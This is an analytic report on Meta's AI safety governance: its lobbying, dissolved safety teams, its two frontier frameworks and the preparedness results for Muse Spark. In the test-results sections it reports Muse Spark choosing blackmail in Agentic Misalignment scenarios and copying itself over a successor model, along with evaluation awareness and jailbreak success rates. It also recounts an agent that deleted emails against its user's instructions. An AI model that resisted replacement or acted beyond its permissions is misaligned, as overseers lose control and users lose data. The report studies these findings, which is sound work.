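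Meta's focus on state primaries looks shrewder than Leading the Future's national campaign. Whether Meta gets weaker AI laws in return will depend on how the new legislators vote.

### Does Meta's position follow its business?

Meta's policy requests often match its business interests. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to declare that training on public data is fair use, while authors were suing it over that question. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay asked for protection of distillation, which Meta uses to train its smaller models. Overriding state AI laws would have saved Meta money, whether or not those laws make people safer.

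Self-interest explains less in the debate over open weights. The nonprofit lab EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li all had concerns about SB 1047, although Li also runs an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Researchers disagreed about it for reasons unrelated to Meta's profits, so the company's interest justifies checking its arguments but not rejecting them.

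Meta has also accepted some rules. It backed the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. That law concerns content rather than catastrophic risk. Meta also signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and in September 2026 Zuckerberg signed Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", another voluntary pact, as Anastasakos reported. On catastrophic risk, Meta has been far more willing to make promises than to support enforceable laws, and its praise for SB 53 is the main exception.

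### The new Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in an election shaped partly by opposition to data centers, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). They take over in January 2027. Meta's fullest list of requests is still in Zuckerberg's August essay. Only one, early government access to the strongest models, is about safety, and he doesn't want it to delay releases. A federal override of state AI laws now seems unlikely to pass unless it comes with real federal rules, since even a Republican Senate rejected a version without them.

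In his November 22 warning, Alexandr Wang asked the whole industry to change course but named no law that Meta would support. Meta's refunds came months earlier, so they weren't a response to the warning. There is no public sign yet that Meta's lobbyists have new instructions. The company's next federal lobbying report, due on January 20, 2027, will list the bills its lobbyists worked on, but the law doesn't require Meta to disclose which side they took.

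## Who does safety work at Meta and who decides on release

Few laws can yet make Meta hold back a dangerous model, so the decision depends largely on the company's own staff and rules. Since 2022 Meta has broken up two teams that looked for harm in its products and handed many routine risk reviews to software. It has also built a new group to test for catastrophic risk. In 2026 that group began publishing its results, some of them embarrassing.

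### The teams Meta broke up

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in products before launch. Layoffs in 2023 shrank the Responsible AI team, and Business Insider reported that it had little autonomy because it had to negotiate its projects with many other parts of the company. That November, The Information reported that Meta was splitting the team up. Most members went to the GenAI organization and others to AI infrastructure.

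Meta said the move would bring these people closer to its products. That can help, because someone who joins a project early can still change the training data, while a separate team may not see a model until it is nearly finished. But the people who moved now worked for managers with launch dates to meet, and Meta had lost an AI team that could question a product without having to ship it.

The GenAI organization did safety work. More than 350 people, including contractors and outside specialists, tried to provoke harmful output from Llama 2. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a separate model that flags dangerous requests and answers. Developers can add it to their products for free but don't have to.

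### Automated risk reviews

Meta reviews new features across its apps for risks, including those to privacy and young people. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and the conditions for launch. The documents suggested that Meta was considering the same approach for sensitive subjects, including AI safety. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new or complex cases. In October it cut more than 100 jobs in the organization that ran the reviews.

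Software can reasonably review a routine change, such as one to a button, but it is hard to recognize which changes are routine. A questionnaire filled in by a team eager to launch is a poor way to find a risk that nobody expected. Human review can fail too, since senior staff had approved the chatbot rules that allowed sensual conversation with children.

### The preparedness team and its director

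A team in Meta Superintelligence Labs called "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" now handles testing for catastrophic risk. It writes the preparedness reports with a separate AI security team. Meta doesn't publish the size of either team.

Meta's rules put a Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of this work but don't name the director. The most likely holder of the post is Summer Yue. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* describes Yue as a director at the lab who previously ran safety and standards at Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's former company. Yue was the only contact on the first preparedness report, in April 2026. Yue and Nathaniel Li, who had led the development of a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, were both contacts on the June report, and Li was the only contact on the July report. Li may have taken over as director by then, or may only have managed that report.

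Yue became briefly famous in February 2026 for losing control of an AI agent, a small example of the problem Yue's team studies. Yue had told OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent not made by Meta, to suggest which emails in Yue's inbox to delete but not to act without permission. It began deleting them anyway and continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer and shut it down. Yue thought the agent had lost the instruction when it condensed its record of a very long task.

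### Virtue AI

In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three of the founders of Virtue AI, a startup that made security tools for AI systems. It also hired other members of the startup's staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Li and Song would work under Nat Friedman, who runs products and applied research, and Koyejo under Robert Fergus at FAIR. None of the three was to report to the risk director, so they would be outside the chain of command that approves releases.

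Song, a Berkeley professor, was the best known of them. Song's job as a vice president of AI research seems to have covered making agents useful as well as safe, judging by *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026).

The arrangement lasted a little over three months. On October 2 Meta said it was letting go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said the lab was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. A Korean article, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), names Song among the June hires but doesn't list who lost their jobs. Meta's statement seems to include Song, so Song has probably left.

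Stone's explanation is consistent with either an ordinary hiring mistake or a quarrel over safety, but no public evidence points to a quarrel. The timing was still unfortunate, because Meta lost these specialists in the same month that it launched its strongest model and published the weights of a slightly older one.

### The two versions of the framework

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta and other developers promised to publish rules for handling severe risks. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from April 2026, adds loss of control. Meta uses this term for a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could have a large effect on the world, and have no practical way to regain that power.

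The framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent and works backward. For each outcome, such as a small group with modest skills making a known biological weapon, Meta describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to it. Staff then test whether a model would contribute substantially to any of those scenarios. An outcome has to meet four criteria to count:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
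- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring the outcome about at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing practical to repair it.

These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they leave out serious harms that build up slowly. If society handed its decisions to AI, as Wang warned in November 2026, it would probably do so in many small steps. The section on loss of control covers part of this danger because it concerns failures of testing and oversight rather than a particular disaster. Meta leaves other gradual harms to its ordinary safety work.

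Meta sorts models into three levels according to the danger they would pose without safeguards.

| Level | What puts a model there in version 2 | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Do not release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
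| Critical | Further development could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't contain the risk | Stop development | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |

Version 2 is most clearly weaker at the critical level, where "develop with mitigations" has replaced the instruction to stop. It would still require a pause, because Meta also promises to continue developing such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. Version 2 is stricter in one respect, since a model can now count as critical while Meta is still building it.

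Under this definition, a model counts as critical only if Meta believes it can't contain the risk of deploying it. If Meta overrates its safeguards, it will classify the model one level too low.

The framework also says Meta will tighten control of critical models' weights to prevent theft, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "technically feasible" already allow for the fact that no company can guarantee a determined government won't steal its files. The commercial condition lets Meta weigh the price of better security against a theft that would mostly harm other people. Oddly, the framework attaches no such condition to the security of models at the high level.

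### Who approves a release

A decision goes roughly like this:

1. Staff test the model, usually in a version without safeguards.
2. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign it a risk level.
3. Staff add safeguards and estimate the risk that remains.
4. The two officers order more tests, require better safeguards or approve the model.

The framework is inconsistent about who must approve a release. The section on decisions lets either officer approve it, while the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Together they suggest that the risk director can ask for changes but Wang makes the final decision. The 2025 version left approval to an unspecified "leadership team", so Meta has at least made clear who is responsible.

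Wang also runs the lab that builds the models and is under the most pressure to release a competitive one. He supervises and can overrule the risk director, who measures the models' dangers. He also controls the director's budget and has to make sure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. Even if Wang takes the risks very seriously, he may find it hard, two days before a launch, to believe an ambiguous test result that would delay it by three months.

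The arrangement has some advantages, because Wang understands the models, can order a fix immediately and can't claim that somebody else made the decision. A committee of outsiders might know too little to challenge the engineers. But Meta could keep Wang's authority to approve a model and also give someone who doesn't work for him the power to block it. OpenAI's board, for example, has a safety committee that can delay a release.

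The role of Meta's board is much vaguer. The framework says only that the directors oversee "product and regulatory compliance" and gives them no vote on a release, even at the critical level. Zuckerberg could overrule Wang, but he controls the shareholder vote, so the directors are not an independent check on him either.

### Promises in version 2

Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner". Muse Spark came out on April 8, 2026, as Ars Technica reported, but its preparedness report is dated April 28. People could use the model for 20 days before they could read the full evidence for releasing it. Meta was faster with Muse Spark 1.1, whose report is dated July 9, the day the model launched.

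Meta also promised a public model spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down. In April it tested Muse Spark against an internal specification that it doesn't appear to have published, so outsiders can't compare the model's behavior with what Meta intended.

Two other promises are hard to check. Meta said it would assess the dangers of models that it uses only internally and send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate", but the public can't tell whether it has sent any. These assessments are important because an AI that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer sees it. Meta also said it was developing a channel for employees to report violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously. The reports would go to Meta's internal governance staff, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Wang, the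 Chief AI Officer, even if an employee was reporting that Wang had approved a dangerous model. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel whose reports also reach the company's directors, except any director the report accuses.

### What Muse Spark's tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains far more detail than the company had published about Llama 4. Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make or use a weapon. It rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower.

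One reason for the high rating was the model's practical knowledge. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while expert virologists had scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties. Knowing how to fix a failed experiment doesn't guarantee the ability to do one, so Meta also tested the model on specific obstacles that an attacker would face. Muse Spark scored 92% on tasks about carrying out an attack and 50% on tasks about biological threats. An unnamed open-weight model matched the first score and did slightly better on the second.

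Meta's main safeguard was refusal. Its system refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of questions about hazardous biology, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison somewhat favors Meta because Meta tested its own model with the finished product's protections but tested rival models through their developer services, which may lack protections found in the rivals' apps.

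A 98% refusal rate also gives less protection against a patient attacker than against a single request. Suppose each dangerous question independently had a 2% chance of getting an answer. Someone who asked 35 of them would get at least one answer with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 51\%.$$

Real failures aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Still, this is why Meta also watches for people who keep asking. Meta postponed a fuller assessment of one of its three biological and chemical outcomes, the development of new weapons by highly skilled groups, although it believed Muse Spark might pose similar risks there.

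Muse Spark's worst result was on Agentic Misalignment, a public test from Anthropic. The model plays an agent inside a company and discovers, for example, that an executive plans to replace it. It can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing the executive. Muse Spark chose the harmful act in 47.7% of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51.4%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

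Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, got similar results. In one scenario, Muse Spark was strongly urged to pursue its goal and encountered information that a successor would replace it. It often copied itself to the successor's server and overwrote the successor. Meta noted that these scenarios were artificial and that the Meta AI assistant couldn't act so freely at the time. That was a fair reason to release the assistant, but it wouldn't have justified releasing an agent with access to people's accounts, which Meta did five months later with newer software.

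The assistant was also fairly easy to trick. Meta tried a series of attacks with each of 202 harmful requests, ending with an AI attacker that adapted its approach over several messages. Muse Spark, the underlying model, eventually complied with 44.6% of the requests, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The finished assistant, in its thinking mode, complied with 63%. Meta traced the problem to the assistant's built-in instructions, which made it more likely to comply, and rewrote them before launch, lowering the figure to 52%. The attacks used direct automated access that ordinary users didn't have.

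Meta published no figures for content safety, which covers the ordinary kinds of harmful material and is the area where its chatbots have the worst record. It said the assistant met internal thresholds, set partly by looking at competitors.

### A model that knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes when someone is testing it. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would look safe until its release. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In its reasoning, the model often attributed its honesty to being tested, and Apollo said this made the results hard to interpret.

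Meta then searched the model's written reasoning for such suspicions. They appeared in an average of 17.6% of samples from public tests and 1.0% from Meta's private ones. Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public tests, or the private ones may have been more realistic.

Meta compared the answers in which the model had voiced suspicion with those in which it hadn't. It reported evidence of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations in its summary, but in 3 of 10 alignment evaluations in the detailed section, which is twice the proportion. The larger total presumably includes tests of dangerous capabilities, where Meta found almost no awareness.

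In all three, the suspicious model behaved better. One test contained questions that the model should decline to answer because the information was missing. It correctly declined 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. But it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of the samples, so its average was

$$0.085 \times 82\% + 0.915 \times 57\% \approx 59\%,$$

only two points higher than it would have been without the suspicion. The difference might also have another cause. A question that looks like an obvious trick is easier to recognize as a test and easier to decline.

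This is decent evidence that awareness the model wrote down didn't distort the published scores much. Meta acknowledged that a model could act on a suspicion without writing it down, which comparing written suspicions can't detect. The awareness doesn't excuse the bad results either, because if Muse Spark knew that Agentic Misalignment was a test, it still chose blackmail and sabotage.

Meta also used PropensityBench, a set of tests from the University of Maryland and Scale AI for whether an agent under pressure will choose a dangerous tool over a safe one. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* presents this as a sign of how much companies rely on academic research. The PropensityBench testing was less independent than Apollo's work, because Meta's own scientists ran it and Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI.

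### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta next tested Muse Spark's parallel "Contemplating" mode. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated June 3, gives the same risk levels as before. The refusal rate on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, so the share of dangerous questions it didn't refuse more than doubled. Meta still described the refusals as state of the art.

Muse Spark 1.1 raised harder questions because outside developers could build agents with it. The figures in the table come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

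| Test | What the percentage measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises solved on the first try | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyScenarioBench | Longer, more realistic attacks completed | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful acts | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
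| MASK | Honest answers under pressure to lie | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Harmful requests that succeeded after attacks | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions that hijacked the agent | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The older model's StrongREJECT v2 figure was 44.6% in April, so Meta must have changed the test or the scoring. The improvement within the July figures is still very large.

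Meta could no longer rule out a high level of cyber risk from Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards. This was a cautious judgment, since the model completed almost none of the realistic attacks and its rivals completed many more. It is some evidence that the team doesn't simply choose the most convenient rating. Meta still released the model, after adding refusals and monitoring and concluding that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

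The fall in harmful acts from 47.7% to 1.1% could mean that three months of work largely fixed the problem, or that the model had learned to recognize a famous test. The model's score on a separate set of tests, which measure how well a model understands its own situation, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. That makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Better results on several other tests, including protection against hijacking, suggest that much of the improvement was real. Realistic tests that the model could not have read about would help distinguish between the two explanations.

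These figures do not apply to Muse Wonder, the larger model that Meta launched in October. The framework requires a new report for any frontier model that Meta trains from scratch.

### Tests before Meta published weights

The April and June reports left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model further to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm. Meta's reason was that users had no access to the weights. Meta tested a version without refusal training, which gives a good idea of what an attacker could get by removing the refusals, but not of what they could add by training the model on, say, specialized virology.

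OpenAI had shown in August 2025 that a developer can check this in advance. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained copies of them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then measured the results.

Meta's most substantial published tests before an open release were for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Two-person teams with little or moderate training spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without. In a separate study, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking exercises first without Llama and then with it. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study. Both experiments were sensible because they measured what people could do and not just the model's knowledge, though small studies can miss a moderate effect. For Llama 4, Meta published brief conclusions and few results.

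Muse Spark Open was a harder case. Meta had rated two earlier versions high for biological risk before safeguards, and Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it published on October 15, was more capable. Refusals, filters and monitoring had reduced the risk in the earlier versions, but Meta cannot enforce these safeguards on someone who has downloaded the weights.

Meta said the open model had met its thresholds after extra safety training. Under Meta's own rules, this means either that the training removed dangerous knowledge in a way that is hard to undo, or that Meta was counting a safeguard that an attacker can remove. The full report should have settled which, but Meta published the weights before the report. Its framework calls for an updated report "promptly" when a closed model becomes an open one, so the delay may not have broken the rules. But people outside Meta could not use the report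 to object before the release, which is the only time an objection to open weights can do any good.

Meta could argue that the release added little danger, since similar models were already available. On the virology test, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6%, and even Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%. The argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the framework, which measures new dangers mostly against what people could do without general-purpose AI. If every company compared its model only with the last one released, the risk could rise a little each time without any release crossing a threshold.

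### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on more than 30 indicators, including testing, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems, and independent experts use it to grade each company. Meta got a D in July 2025, placing fifth of seven companies, and another D that December, placing sixth of eight. The highest grade both times was Anthropic's C+. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so its choice of indicators reflects a view about what companies should do.

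SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated Meta more favorably than the Future of Life Institute did. In July 2025, it scored companies on how well they manage risk and gave Meta 22%, behind Anthropic's 35% and OpenAI's 33% but slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI focuses on companies' written policies, so Meta could earn credit for a carefully structured framework. The institute gives more weight to conduct, which probably explains much of the difference.

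The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tracks whether developers disclose 100 kinds of information. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, after it released Llama 4 without a full technical paper.

All these grades predate version 2 of the framework and the Muse reports. The reports should improve Meta's marks for disclosure, but they give graders less reason to raise its marks for governance, since Wang still approves the models his own lab builds.
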